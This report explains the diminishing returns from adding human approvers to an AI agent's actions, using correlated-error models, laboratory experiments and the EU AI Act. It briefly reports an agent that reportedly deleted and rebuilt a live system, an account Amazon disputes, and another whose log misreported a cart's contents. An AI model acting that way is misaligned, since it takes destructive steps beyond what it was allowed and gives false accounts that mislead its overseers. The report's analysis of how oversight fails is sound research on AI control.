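# Diminishing returns from adding human approvers to an AI agent's actions

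## What a second approval is meant to do

An AI agent is a program built on a language model that carries out tasks by taking actions, such as running commands, editing files, sending messages or moving money. Many organisations that use agents require a person, called the approver or reviewer, to approve the riskier actions before the agent takes them. Some require approval from two people. This requirement, known as the two-person rule or four-eyes principle, is much older than AI.

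Adding a second approver seems worthwhile because it takes only some of a colleague's time for each action and, by simple arithmetic, should stop most of the bad actions that the first approver let through. Nearly all the evidence on how many a second approver stops in practice comes from laboratory teams, medicine, software and finance. There is little direct evidence on several people approving one AI agent's actions, so most claims about agents are inferences from those other fields.

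### How an approval gate works

Suppose an engineer at an online shop asks an agent to find out why the order page has become slow. The agent reads some logs and finds a very large table of old order events in the production database, the live database that customers' purchases depend on. It searches the shop's code for any use of the table, finds none, and proposes to delete every row more than 90 days old. This would make the page faster. But the refunds team runs a monthly job, kept in a separate code repository, that reads those rows. The deletion would therefore be harmful, and nobody could tell that from the command alone.

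Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing division, describes how to build an approval gate in its guidance page *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*. A classifier sorts each proposed action by risk. Reading data needs no approval, a low-risk write needs one reviewer, and deletions, financial transactions and external messages need something stricter, which may or may not mean several reviewers. AWS recommends that fixed rules make the final classification, because hostile text could manipulate a language model into marking a dangerous request as low-risk. If an action needs approval, the workflow pauses and sends a request to an approval application, which should show the reviewer the proposed command, the agent's reasoning, the data it used and the likely consequences. The workflow then runs or cancels the action according to the reviewer's decision. If nobody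 answers in time, the request goes to someone else or the system applies a safe default, usually blocking the action. The system logs the reviewer's name, the time and the decision.

AWS also warns against sending every action to a human, because this leads to rubber-stamping. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, a position paper on human oversight, point out that an approver has to judge each step as an expert in the task would, while also keeping track of the agent's plan, its earlier actions and what might go wrong next. Users who face one prompt after another stop paying close attention to what they approve. In the database example, a reviewer who reads only the command and the agent's explanation will probably approve it, but probably wouldn't if they asked which other teams use the table.

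### Scoring a reviewer

If the reviewer refuses the harmful deletion, that is a catch. If the reviewer approves it, that is a miss. There is also an opposite error, the false block, in which the reviewer refuses an action that would have done no harm, such as deleting a table that really is unused. Suppose that over some months the agent proposes 1,100 changes, of which 100 are harmful and 1,000 harmless. A reviewer who blocks 70 of the harmful ones has a catch rate of 70% and a miss rate of 30%. If the same reviewer also blocks 50 of the harmless ones, the false-block rate is 5%. (These numbers are invented. In most real queues harmful actions would be much rarer.)

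A catch rate alone says little about how good a reviewer is, since anyone can reach 100% by refusing everything. Signal detection theory, a branch of psychology and statistics, deals with this by splitting performance into two parts. It assumes that every proposed action leaves the reviewer with some level of suspicion. Harmless actions produce levels that scatter in a bell curve around a low value, harmful actions produce levels that scatter around a higher one, and the two curves overlap. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the centres of the two curves, in units of their common spread. The criterion is the level of suspicion above which the reviewer blocks. Sensitivity follows from the two observed rates:

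d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false-block rate)

The function z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 70% becomes 0.52 and 5% becomes −1.64. The reviewer above therefore has a d′ of about 2.17. The table compares that reviewer with three others, with the criterion measured from the centre of the harmless curve.

| Reviewer | d′ | Criterion | Harmful actions caught, of 100 | Harmless actions blocked, of 1,000 |
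|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 2.17 | 2.33 | 44 | 10 |
| The reviewer above | 2.17 | 1.64 | 70 | 50 |
| Wary | 2.17 | 1.28 | 81 | 100 |
| Better informed | 2.93 | 1.64 | 90 | 50 |

The lenient and the wary reviewer are equally good at telling harmful actions from harmless ones. The wary one catches almost twice as many harmful actions but also makes ten times as many false blocks. The better-informed reviewer, who perhaps has a list of every job that reads the database, catches more harmful actions without such an increase in false blocks. So when a company adds an approver and its catch rate goes up, the cause may be better judgement or only more refusals.

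### Two reasons to require two people

Organisations adopt two-person rules for two reasons, and it matters which one applies. One is to catch honest mistakes. For example, the second reviewer might know about the refunds job when the first did not. The benefit then depends entirely on what the second reviewer notices that the first missed.

The other reason to require a second approval is to stop one dishonest or coerced person from misusing the agent. An engineer who wants to sell customer records could tell the agent to copy them to an outside account and then approve the request. A blackmailer could force the engineer to do this, and a thief could do it with the engineer's password. If a second person must also approve under a separate login, the engineer has to recruit a colleague, deceive one or steal another password, each of which adds a risk of discovery. Even a colleague who only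 skims requests provides some protection, because they are another witness and their name is in the log. The rule fails when approvers collude, share logins or habitually approve a friend's requests as a favour.

A two-person rule can therefore catch very few additional mistakes and still be worth keeping as protection against insiders, such as a bank employee who could otherwise release payments alone. Conversely, two honest reviewers who share one administrator account might catch many mistakes, even though either of them could bypass the rule alone. The rest of this report is about how many honest mistakes an additional approver stops.

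### Where such rules exist

The clearest legal example is in the European Union's AI Act. Article 14 requires human oversight of AI systems that the law classes as high-risk, and paragraph 5 adds a two-person rule for remote biometric identification. The European Commission's *Recital 17* page defines remote biometric identification as identifying people without their active involvement, typically at a distance, by comparing their biometric data with a reference database. Face recognition on a camera feed is the obvious example. According to the Commission's *Article 14* page, an organisation using such a system may not act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it.

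This rule is meant to guard against error. *Recital 73*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, cites the serious consequences of an incorrect match for the person concerned. The recital also keeps the burden light. The two people may come from one organisation, one of them may be the system's operator, and it may be enough for the system to log their separate checks automatically. Neither the article nor the recital requires that the second person be unaware of the first one's answer. An operator could confirm a match and pass it to a colleague with the verdict attached, and this would arguably count as separate verification, though it would be a much weaker safeguard against error than two independent checks.

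The two-person requirement does not apply to systems used in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if it would be disproportionate under EU or national law. A state would be most likely to use remote identification in those fields, so the rule may cover only a fairly small part of what it appears to cover.

The EU's requirement for a second verifier also does not apply yet, so there is no EU experience to show whether the second verifier catches much. The high-risk obligations were due to start on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the date for this class of system to 2 December 2027. Systems already on the market by then come under the obligations only if their design changes significantly afterwards,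 but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

Software companies have more experience, and Amazon's is the most discussed. In December 2025 its engineers let Kiro, an AI coding agent made by AWS, change a live system. According to a Financial Times report that The Decoder summarised in *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, Kiro chose to delete and rebuild the environment, and a 13-hour interruption followed. Such a change would normally have needed a second person's approval, but the newspaper reported that the engineers did not need one because AWS treated the tool as an extension of its operator and gave it the same permissions.

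Amazon rejected much of this account. It attributed the interruption to user error, specifically a misconfigured role, and argued that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or with a manual change. It added that the incident affected one service, a tool for tracking cloud spending, in one of 39 regions, and brought no customer inquiries. Both accounts agree that the engineer had broader permissions than expected and that AWS afterwards made peer review mandatory for production access. A colleague might well have objected to deleting a whole environment, but since no second approval took place in December, the case cannot show how often a second reviewer catches what a first one misses.

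In March 2026, after several outages of Amazon's retail site, the Financial Times reported that junior and mid-level engineers would now need a senior engineer's sign-off for AI-assisted changes. The Decoder repeated this as fact in *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*. Amazon told Rogelberg (2026, *‘Proceed with caution’*) that it required no such sign-off, and in a public correction it called reports of new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools false. Amazon said that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool, when an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki, and that none involved AI-written code. However, Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, cited a Financial Times finding that an early version of an internal document had named "GenAI-assisted changes"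 as a factor and that someone had deleted the phrase before a meeting.

NDTV, relaying Business Insider's account of internal documents, reported that Amazon required engineers to get two people to review a change before making it, as part of a 90-day "code safety reset" for about 335 of its most critical retail systems. One of the outages that prompted the reset, on 5 March, led to 6.3 million lost orders and followed a production change that had skipped the formal documentation and approval process.

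These reports can be reconciled. Amazon could deny the AI-specific sign-off and still run the reset, because the reset's rule covers every change to certain critical systems, whether or not AI was involved. This is an interpretation of the published statements, and Amazon has not offered it. More important for anyone deciding whether to add an approver, none of these accounts includes the number of bad changes that the additional reviewers stopped.

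### The promise of multiplication

Without such numbers, the usual case for a second approver rests on multiplication. Suppose that both people must approve an action and that each of them, working alone, misses 30% of harmful actions. (The 30% is a round number for easy arithmetic, not the rate that researchers have measured for single approvers in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.) Of 100 harmful database changes, the first approver lets 30 through. The second misses 30% of those, which leaves 9, and a third would leave 2.7. In general, if each approver has a miss rate m, the share of harmful actions that all n approvers miss, or their joint miss rate, is mⁿ.

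Returns diminish even under these assumptions. The first reviewer stops 70 harmful changes, the second another 21, the third 6.3 and a fourth fewer than 2. Each added reviewer's marginal catch, the extra share of harmful changes they stop, is 30% of the previous reviewer's.

A second reviewer also adds false blocks. If each reviewer independently refuses 5% of harmless changes, the two together refuse 9.75%, or about 98 of the 1,000. The wary reviewer in the table, working alone, blocked about as many harmless changes and caught 81 harmful ones. The shop could therefore have had about half of the second reviewer's 21 extra catches by asking its first reviewer to be more suspicious. The other half, roughly ten in a hundred harmful changes, is what the second reviewer's judgement adds, even under the most favourable assumptions.

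The weak point of the calculation is the step from 30 to 9, which assumes that the second reviewer misses 30% of the changes the first one missed, just as in any other batch. But one competent person has already missed all 30 of those changes. The deletion that breaks the refunds job is likely to be among them, because it looks harmless to anyone who sees only what the agent found. If the second reviewer sees the same screen and knows the same things, the miss rate on those 30 could be well above 30%. How far it rises depends on the miss correlation (φ), the degree to which two reviewers' misses fall on the same harmful actions. The multiplication assumes that φ is zero and that both people work as hard as either would alone. On those assumptions, two reviewers who each miss 30% should together miss 9%, and three should miss 2.7%.

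## How overlapping errors shrink the gain

The calculation that gave 9% needs one more term if φ is above zero. Score each harmful action 1 if a reviewer misses it and 0 if the reviewer catches it. When both reviewers have the miss rate m, each set of scores has an average of m and a variance of m(1 − m). The miss correlation φ is the ordinary correlation between the two sets, which is their covariance divided by that variance. The covariance also equals the joint miss rate minus m², the rate under independence. Putting the two together gives

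joint miss rate = m² + φm(1 − m)

With m = 0.30 and φ = 0.4, this comes to 0.09 + 0.084 = 0.174. Two approvers would let through 17.4 of the shop's 100 harmful database changes, not 9. (Like the 30%, the 0.4 is an assumption for illustration.)

When φ is 0.4, the second approver's chance of missing one of the 30 changes that the first let through is m + φ(1 − m), or 58% instead of 30%. The second approver's marginal catch is m(1 − m)(1 − φ), so φ is the fraction of the gain expected from independent errors that is lost. Here, that leaves 12.6 extra catches instead of 21. If φ is 1, the second approver adds nothing. φ can also be negative if each person is good at spotting what the other overlooks, in which case the pair catches more than two independent approvers would.

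If the two reviewers have different miss rates, the formula becomes m₁m₂ + φ√(m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂)), and φ can no longer reach 1. For miss rates of 30% and 10%, its maximum is about 0.51. At that value, the weaker reviewer misses everything the better one misses, and so adds no catches.

φ should be calculated from harmful actions only. If two reviewers make completely independent errors and each block 70% of harmful changes and 5% of harmless ones, their decisions over the whole queue of 1,100 changes still have a correlation of about 0.36, because both can usually tell harmful from harmless. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) separates correct from incorrect items for this reason when it analyses repeated judgements by language models. In the pooled data, two of its models seemed to have much more correlated judgements than the rest, but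 the difference vanished after the separation.

### Three or more reviewers

φ describes pairs of reviewers, and it does not settle how often three people miss the same action. For that one has to assume something about how harmful actions vary in difficulty. The beta-binomial model assumes that each harmful action has its own probability of getting past a reviewer. This might be close to 0 for a command that deletes the customer table and close to 1 for the deletion that breaks the refunds job. Given that probability, reviewers err independently. The probabilities themselves follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, with an average of m. The more they pile up at the two ends, the higher φ is. Nicola and Goyal (1990), in *Modeling of correlated failures and community error recovery in multiversion software*, proposed this model for a similar problem, in which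 several versions of a program fail together.

Each time someone misses a harmful action, it becomes more likely that the action is a hard one, so the next person is more likely to miss it too. If k reviewers have already missed it, the next one's chance of doing so is

(m(1 − φ) + kφ) / (1 − φ + kφ)

With m = 0.30 and φ = 0.4, the chance that a reviewer misses a harmful action that all earlier reviewers missed is 30% for the first reviewer, 58% for the second, 70% for the third, 77% for the fourth and 81% for the fifth. Multiplying these chances in sequence gives the joint miss rates in the table, which counts misses and extra catches per 100 harmful actions.

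| Reviewers | Joint misses, independent | Marginal catch, independent | Joint misses, φ = 0.4 | Marginal catch, φ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.0 | 70.0 | 30.0 | 70.0 |
| 2 | 9.0 | 21.0 | 17.4 | 12.6 |
| 3 | 2.7 | 6.3 | 12.2 | 5.2 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 1.9 | 9.3 | 2.8 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 7.6 | 1.8 |

Four reviewers whose errors overlap do slightly worse than two whose errors are independent. The fourth and fifth reviewers add more than they would if errors were independent, but only because the earlier reviewers have missed more.

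The figures for three or more reviewers depend on the shape of the beta distribution. Suppose instead that no reviewer can catch about 15 of the 100 harmful changes, and that reviewers miss 18% of the others independently. A single reviewer still misses 30% and a pair still misses 17.4%, so φ is still 0.4. But three reviewers miss 15.1% and four miss 14.7%, so the third catches only 2.3 more changes and the fourth fewer than one. Two companies with the same φ could therefore get different results from adding a third approver.

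*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) has data that can test the two versions, though its judges were language models, not people. Nine models read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli counted an answer as wrong if it differed from the majority view of 100 human annotators. The models' average error rate was about 32.5% and their average φ was 0.391, both close to the example here. From those two numbers, the beta-binomial model predicts that all nine will be wrong on 4.7% of items and all nine right on 28.8%. The observed figures were 5.1% and 29%. The version with universal blind spots predicts that all nine will be wrong on about 16% of items, and independence predicts less than one item in 1,000. So the beta-binomial seems a reasonable default. Human approvers who all work from one summary screen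 might still be closer to the blind-spot version, since none of them would see a fact missing from the screen.

### Shared and private noise

Joint miss rates don't account for false blocks. Sorkin and Dai (1994) avoid this problem in *Signal-Detection Analysis of the Ideal Group* by using sensitivity. Their ideal group reaches the highest accuracy possible given its members' abilities.

In the model, each reviewer's suspicion of an action contains random noise from two sources. Shared noise pushes everyone's suspicion the same way, as when the agent gives a persuasive but mistaken explanation. Private noise affects only one reviewer, who may be tired or remember a similar command going wrong. The judgment correlation ρ is the fraction of the total variance that comes from shared noise. The group adds up its members' suspicion and blocks the action if the total exceeds a criterion.

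For n equally able reviewers the result takes only a few steps. Adding their suspicion levels moves the centres of the harmless and harmful curves n times as far apart, to nd′. Each reviewer contributes a variance of 1 to the total, and each of the n(n − 1) ordered pairs contributes ρ, so the variance of the sum is n + n(n − 1)ρ. Dividing the distance by the square root of the variance gives

group d′ = d′ × √(n / (1 + ρ(n − 1)))

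If reviewers' errors are uncorrelated (ρ = 0), their combined sensitivity grows with the square root of the number of reviewers, without limit. If ρ is positive, combined sensitivity approaches a ceiling of d′/√ρ, where d′ is the sensitivity of a single reviewer, because adding reviewers averages out the noise unique to each one but not the noise they share.

The next table starts from the earlier reviewer with a d′ of 2.17. Each cell gives the group's d′ and, in brackets, how many of every 100 harmful changes the group catches if its overall false-block rate is 5%.

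| Reviewers | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.25 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.17 (70) | 2.17 (70) | 2.17 (70) |
| 2 | 3.07 (92) | 2.74 (86) | 2.50 (81) |
| 3 | 3.76 (98) | 3.07 (92) | 2.66 (84) |
| 4 | 4.34 (over 99) | 3.28 (95) | 2.74 (86) |
| 5 | 4.85 (over 99) | 3.43 (96) | 2.80 (88) |
| Ceiling | none | 4.34 (over 99) | 3.07 (92) |

When the correlation between reviewers' errors is ρ = 0.5, an unlimited number of reviewers does no better than two independent ones. Adding a second reviewer at this correlation provides more than a third of the improvement in d′ that unlimited extra reviewers could bring.

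ρ and φ are different numbers because a yes-or-no decision throws away most of what a reviewer thought. Two people can have similar doubts about an action and still fall on opposite sides of their criteria. For reviewers who each miss 30%, a ρ of 0.25 produces a φ of about 0.15, and a ρ of 0.5 produces a φ of about 0.32. A φ of 0.4 requires a ρ of about 0.61. With that value, the shared-noise model gives joint miss rates of 12.3%, 9.5% and 7.8% for three, four and five separate yes-or-no reviewers, almost the same as the beta-binomial.

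The model also shows how much of a second approver's contribution is better judgement and how much is only extra refusals. Suppose ρ is 0.61, either approver can block a change, and each alone blocks 5% of harmless changes. Together they block about 8.4% of harmless changes and catch 82.6% of harmful ones. A single approver suspicious enough to block 8.4% of harmless changes would catch about 78.6% of harmful ones. The second approver adds 12.6 catches per hundred harmful changes, but the shop could have had nearly nine of those by asking the first to be warier. The second approver's judgement therefore adds only about four, compared with about ten when the two approvers' errors are independent.

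### Counting correlated reviewers as independent ones

The limit is not peculiar to approvals. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, studied a decision-maker who consults several sources whose errors are correlated, such as forecasters. They showed that a set of dependent sources is worth the same as a smaller set of independent ones, and called the upper bounds on its precision "remarkably low". Broomell and Budescu, in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, state the result for the case in which every pair of experts has the same correlation:

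equivalent number of independent experts = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

This is the fraction under the square root in the formula for group d′. It stays below 1/ρ however large n becomes, which is four experts at ρ = 0.25 and two at ρ = 0.5. Kohli applied the same formula to yes-or-no errors, with φ in place of ρ, and found that the nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes, with a ceiling of about 2.6. For human annotators on three sets of items, Kohli lists 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes. If those figures come from the same formula, the annotators' average φ was below 0.25 on every set, lower than the models'. But the annotators' own majority defined the right answer, which makes their errors look less shared than they might otherwise.

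Broomell and Budescu list correlations between human experts' estimates in several fields: 0.60 among thirteen managers and salespeople at *Time* magazine forecasting advertising pages, 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine, and as high as 0.97 in sports forecasting. These figures overstate how much error the experts share, because two forecasters who are both right also agree. Pooling harmful and harmless actions overstates φ in the same way. The figures should therefore not be used unadjusted as values of ρ in the formula, where they would make a second opinion look nearly worthless.

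Overlap also makes agreement less informative. A change that both approvers passed looks the same whether both were right or both missed the same problem. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) studied ten AI judges whose errors had an average correlation of 0.206, and found that even a unanimous verdict carried only as much evidence as 3.51 independent judges would provide. In *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026) simulated panels with one common source of noise and also found that unanimous errors were more frequent than they would be if the advisers erred independently.

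People don't seem to allow for overlapping errors. In an experiment described in Sorkin (2002), *Assessing and Improving Team Decision Making*, participants judged a display, saw estimates from simulated teammates and then made a final decision. In one condition, two sets of teammates carried equal information in total, but the members of one set were individually more accurate and had correlated estimates, while those in the other were less accurate and independent. Participants gave more weight to the correlated set. The bias was small but highly significant, and it suggests that a manager who sees two matching approvals may trust them too much.

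### Reviewers of unequal ability

The formula for equal reviewers gives everyone's suspicion the same weight. If some reviewers are more sensitive than others, the ideal group listens to them more. With independent noise, each person's weight is proportional to that person's d′. With shared noise the adjustment is larger. For two reviewers, the ideal weights are proportional to

d′₁ − ρd′₂ and d′₂ − ρd′₁

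If the second reviewer's d′ is only ρ times the first's, the ideal weight on the second reviewer's judgment is zero. At ρ = 0.5, a second reviewer half as sensitive as the first adds nothing, even though they would catch a fair number of harmful actions working alone. If their d′ is lower still, the ideal weight is negative, because their suspicion mainly reflects the shared noise, which the group should subtract. No real approval process would treat a colleague's objection as a reason to go ahead, so in practice such a reviewer either adds nothing or makes the group's decisions worse.

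A less able reviewer can be the better second approver if their errors differ more from the first approver's. Adding a second approver with the same d′ as the first, 2.17, and a ρ of 0.5 raises the pair's d′ to 2.50. Adding a weaker approver with a d′ of 1.5 and fully independent noise raises it to 2.64. According to Broomell and Budescu, Hogarth argued in 1978 that an expert who lowers a panel's average correlation can be worth more than one with a better individual record. For the database deletion, someone from the refunds team might be a better choice than a second database engineer, even if the engineer is better at reviewing database changes in general.

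### The gauge experiment

Sorkin, Hays and West tested the model on real groups in the first experiment of *Signal Detection Analysis of Group Decision Making* (2001). *Analysis of Group Performance in Visual Signal Detection* (Hays, 1995), a master's thesis, describes the experiment in detail. Eight students looked at a screen with nine vertical gauges for about a third of a second. On half the trials the computer drew all nine readings from a bell curve centred on 4, and on the other half from one centred on 5. The students had to decide which curve the readings came from. Hays made the task harder by increasing the spread of the readings.

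The students first worked alone, then in groups of two, four, six and seven. In the groups, each member had a separate screen, and they talked for as long as they liked before one of them, chosen at random, entered a single answer. The computer then showed whether it was right. In some sessions the members' readings were independent. In others Hays built each reading partly from a random number shared by the whole group and partly from a private one, so that readings at the same position on any two screens had a correlation of 0.25. This experiment is valuable because the researchers set the amount of overlap themselves, whereas in most studies of reviewers they can only estimate it.

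Working alone, the students averaged a d′ of 0.76 on the hardest version. A d′ of 1 corresponds to about 69% correct answers when both kinds of trial are equally common.

| Group size | Spread of readings | d′, independent screens | d′, correlated screens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.0 (hardest) | 1.02 | 0.97 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 2.17 | 1.94 |
| 4 | 3.0 | 1.24 | 0.99 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 1.97 | 1.61 |
| 6 | 2.5 | 1.62 | 1.46 |
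| 7 | 3.0 | 1.37 | 1.19 |
| 7 | 2.5 | 1.57 | 1.70 |

Correlation lowered accuracy in six of the seven comparisons. On the hardest version, the effect was statistically significant when all group sizes were combined, and four people with correlated screens did no better than two with independent ones. With correlated screens, the improvement from two members to seven was too small to be statistically significant. The one comparison in which correlation did not lower accuracy was seven people on a slightly easier version. It had only 400 trials with correlated screens and 800 with independent ones, and the groups did not have the same members, so the result may well be chance.

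The losses on the hardest version were 5% of d′ for pairs, 20% for groups of four and 13% for groups of seven. A ρ of 0.25 should have produced losses of 11%, 24% and 37%. The losses were probably smaller because the students' impressions overlapped less than their screens did. A perfect reader of the gauges would have had a d′ of 1.0. The students' d′ was 0.76, which implies that a little under 60% of the variance in their impressions came from the gauges and the rest from their own eyes and attention. If the rest was independent between students, a correlation of 0.25 between screens becomes about 0.15 between impressions, and the expected losses fall to about 7%, 17% and 27%. These figures fit the results well for pairs and fours but less well for sevens. The experiment supports the direction of the effect and its rough size in small groups, but it is weak evidence about large ones.

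Hays also estimated how much each member's screen influenced the group's answer. In one set of sessions, two members of a group of four had much clearer gauges than the other two. Nobody told them this, but the group still gave nearly the ideal amount of extra weight to the members with clear gauges. When everybody's gauges were equally clear, personal matters seem to have affected the weights. One of the best individual performers was quiet and tended to get too little weight, and a student who had kept her group waiting for two sessions in a row got a negative weight.

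### Where human approval departs from the model

The ideal group combines how suspicious each person is, so two people who are each slightly uneasy can block an action together. An approval tool usually records only a yes or a no from each person, so the same two people may both approve. The benefit therefore depends on the voting rule as well as on ρ, and the catch rates in the shared-noise table are optimistic for a company whose approvers never talk to each other.

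The model also treats everyone's effort as fixed, although Sorkin, Hays and West found that members of larger groups did their individual part of the task slightly less well. The model's only sources of noise are the evidence and the person, but a second approver can often see that a colleague has already said yes, which makes their errors overlap more.

The students also had advantages that approvers lack. Half of their trials contained the signal, and they learned the right answer within seconds. Approvers may go weeks without seeing a harmful action and may never hear about one that got through, so they have a much harder time learning how suspicious to be or which colleague's doubts deserve attention.

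Real harmful actions also differ in kind, whereas the model gives them all a single bell curve of suspicion. If an action's danger depends on a fact that no reviewer has, the action may arouse no more suspicion than a harmless one. For such actions, d′ is zero for every reviewer and every group of reviewers.

Finally, each student in a group had a separate screen with at least partly different readings, whereas approvers normally look at the same request. If two students had looked at identical gauges, anything misleading in the readings would have misled both, and only the noise from their own eyes and attention would have differed. By the estimate above, ρ would then have been nearly 0.6, which gives a φ of a little under 0.4 for reviewers who each miss 30%. This is a rough calculation from one laboratory task, but it suggests that the 0.4 in the worked example is not extreme for two people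 reading the same screen. With a shared screen, the ceiling d′/√ρ equals the sensitivity of one person who reads the screen perfectly.

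## Why two reviewers miss the same harmful action

The misses of two approvers who have never spoken to each other can still be correlated, with a φ of 0.4, because some harmful actions are harder to recognise than others. Their misses overlap more if they rely on the same evidence or if one knows what the other decided. Discussing the action may not help much, because people tend to talk about what they all already know.

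### Some harmful actions are hard for everyone

Software engineers met this problem in the 1980s. To make critical programs more reliable, some of them had several teams write separate versions from one specification, ran all the versions and used the majority's answer. They usually assumed that versions written independently would fail independently. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that this assumption is unlikely to be true.

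Their argument carries over to approvers. Let an action's difficulty, θ, be the share of all potential reviewers who would miss it. Two reviewers chosen at random and working apart both miss it with probability θ². Over all harmful actions, the joint miss rate is therefore the average of θ², and the average of a square always equals the square of the average plus the variance. If m is the average miss rate,

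joint miss rate = m² + variance of θ

The variance in miss rates across harmful actions is zero only if all of them are equally hard to spot, regardless of how hard they are on average. If reviewers missed each harmful action exactly half the time, their errors would be independent and a pair would miss 25% of harmful actions.

Suppose instead that 90 of every 100 harmful actions are easy to catch and 10 are hard. A reviewer misses 10% of the easy ones and 90% of the hard ones. The deletion that breaks the refunds job would be one of the hard ones. The table shows how many harmful actions get past every reviewer.

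| Reviewers | Easy actions missed, of 90 | Hard actions missed, of 10 | Joint misses, of 100 | Joint misses if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.0 | 9.0 | 18.0 | 18.0 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 8.1 | 9.0 | 3.2 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 7.3 | 7.4 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 0.0 | 6.6 | 6.6 | 0.1 |

The second reviewer catches 8.1 of the 9 easy actions that the first let through, but only 0.9 of the 9 hard ones. Nine-tenths of the actions still missed are hard, so the third reviewer catches only 1.6 more. These numbers give a φ of 0.39 between two reviewers' misses, even though the reviewers did not communicate.

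Even a few hard cases matter if the target failure rate is very low. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's hypothetical examples, on almost 99% of inputs no version of the program fails, and the average version fails on 2 inputs in 10,000. If failures were independent, a majority vote among five versions would bring the failure rate below one in a billion. Because the failures cluster on a small set of inputs, reaching that rate takes seventeen versions.

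An action's difficulty also depends on who reviews it. The deletion is hard for database engineers but easy for the refunds team. Suppose two reviewers each find ten actions in every hundred hard, but a different ten. On average, 2.6 of the hundred get past both reviewers, fewer than the 3.2 expected from independent errors. The formula above describes the average pair drawn from a single pool, so it applies to a company that always draws both approvers from one team.

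### A test with 27 programs

Knight and Leveson (1986) tested independence directly in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They had 27 students at two universities each write a program for a simple anti-missile system that decided from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The students worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass 200 tests to be accepted. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more tests and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

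Six of the programs never failed, and the average failure rate was about 0.07%. But two or more programs failed on the same test in 1,255 cases, and the published statistics imply that there would have been only about 126 such cases if the programs had failed independently. On two of the tests, eight programs failed.

About half of the faults appeared in more than one program. For example, four students assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was the same as comparing the angles, which is false in borderline cases because computers round numbers. Students at the two universities made the same kinds of mistake, and the program written by the most experienced real-time programmer shared several faults with others.

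The experiment is strong evidence that the programs did not fail independently, but when one program failed, a second would still usually have been right. According to the published counts, another program chosen at random failed on the same test about 1.8% of the time. That is roughly 26 times the average failure rate, but the correlation between failures (φ) was only about 0.02. Two approvers' mistakes probably overlap much more, because approvers check an answer that someone else has proposed, whereas the students who wrote the programs each worked out an answer from scratch.

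Knight and Leveson suggested that testing may remove the faults peculiar to one version of a program and leave those that several versions share. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* analyses this trade-off, since debugging makes each version more reliable but may also make the versions more alike. Something similar probably happens before an agent's request reaches a person. Fixed rules and the agent's own tests stop many of the obvious mistakes, so a disproportionate share of the harmful actions that reach the approvers are hard to spot.

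### What independence would require

Difficulty is a common cause, meaning that it influences both reviewers' verdicts even though neither influences the other. Philosophers have studied common causes in connection with Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. According to the theorem, if jurors are each more likely to be right than wrong and they err independently, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the jury grows.

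In *Independent opinions*, Dietrich and Spiekermann (2013) distinguish four meanings of independence and argue that the causes behind people's opinions determine which of them applies. In *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, Dietrich and List point out that the classical jury theorem rests on a demanding condition, that the truth about the defendant is the latest common cause of the jurors' votes. In an approval queue, this would mean that two reviewers' verdicts were connected only by whether the action was harmful, and each reviewer would need a separate way of finding that out.

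Jurors usually hear the same evidence in court, so the truth affects their votes only through that shared evidence. In Dietrich and List's model, as such a jury grows, the chance of a correct majority approaches the chance that the evidence is not misleading, rather than 100%. Similarly, if an agent's requests make 5% of harmful actions look completely safe and every approver relies on those requests, adding approvers cannot reduce the share of harmful actions that they all miss below 5%.

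Two reviewers who work apart may err independently on a single action with fixed evidence. But Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016) argue in *Jury Theorems* that voters' independence and competence are in fundamental tension, and the difficulty example has the same tension. The reviewers' errors are independent on any one of the ten hard actions, but each reviewer is wrong nine times in ten. Each correctly judges 82% of the harmful actions in the whole queue, but across that queue their errors are no longer independent.

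### The same evidence

Approvers of an agent's action often see only what the agent, or the software around it, shows them. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) watched twelve people supervise a web-browsing agent. One participant was ordering a pizza and added two side dishes. The agent's log listed three items in the cart, and the participant believed it, but the cart held only two. A second reviewer who read the same log would probably have believed it too, while one who opened the cart would have seen the mistake. In the researchers' wider set of studies, people who accepted a wrong answer often justified this by saying the agent had followed a reasonable process, so a plausible account of the process can mislead every reviewer who reads it.

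Reviewers can also share a shortcut. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers about how they oversee software agents. One shortcut the paper describes is treating passing tests as a guarantee that the agent's code is correct. If two approvers both do this, both will miss a change that breaks something the tests don't cover. Neither study had two people judge the same action, so this shared failure is an inference from how single reviewers behaved.

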